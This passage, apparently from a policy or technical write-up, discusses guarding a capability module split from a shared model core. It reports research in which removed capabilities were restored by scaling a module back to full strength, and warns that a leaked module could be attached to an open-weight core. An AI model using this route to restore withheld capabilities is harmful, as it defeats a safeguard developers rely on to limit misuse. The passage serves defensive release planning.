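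The developer also has to guard the module. Roland and colleagues found that they could restore a capability just by turning its module's contribution back up from zero to full strength, with no loss of general performance. In their 800-million-parameter models, each module had 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the hosted and open-weight releases share a core, anyone who obtains the module could attach it to the published core, probably with little or no training. The developer should let the laboratory use the module through the hosted service instead of giving it a copy, or train the open-weight model separately so that the module doesn't work with it.
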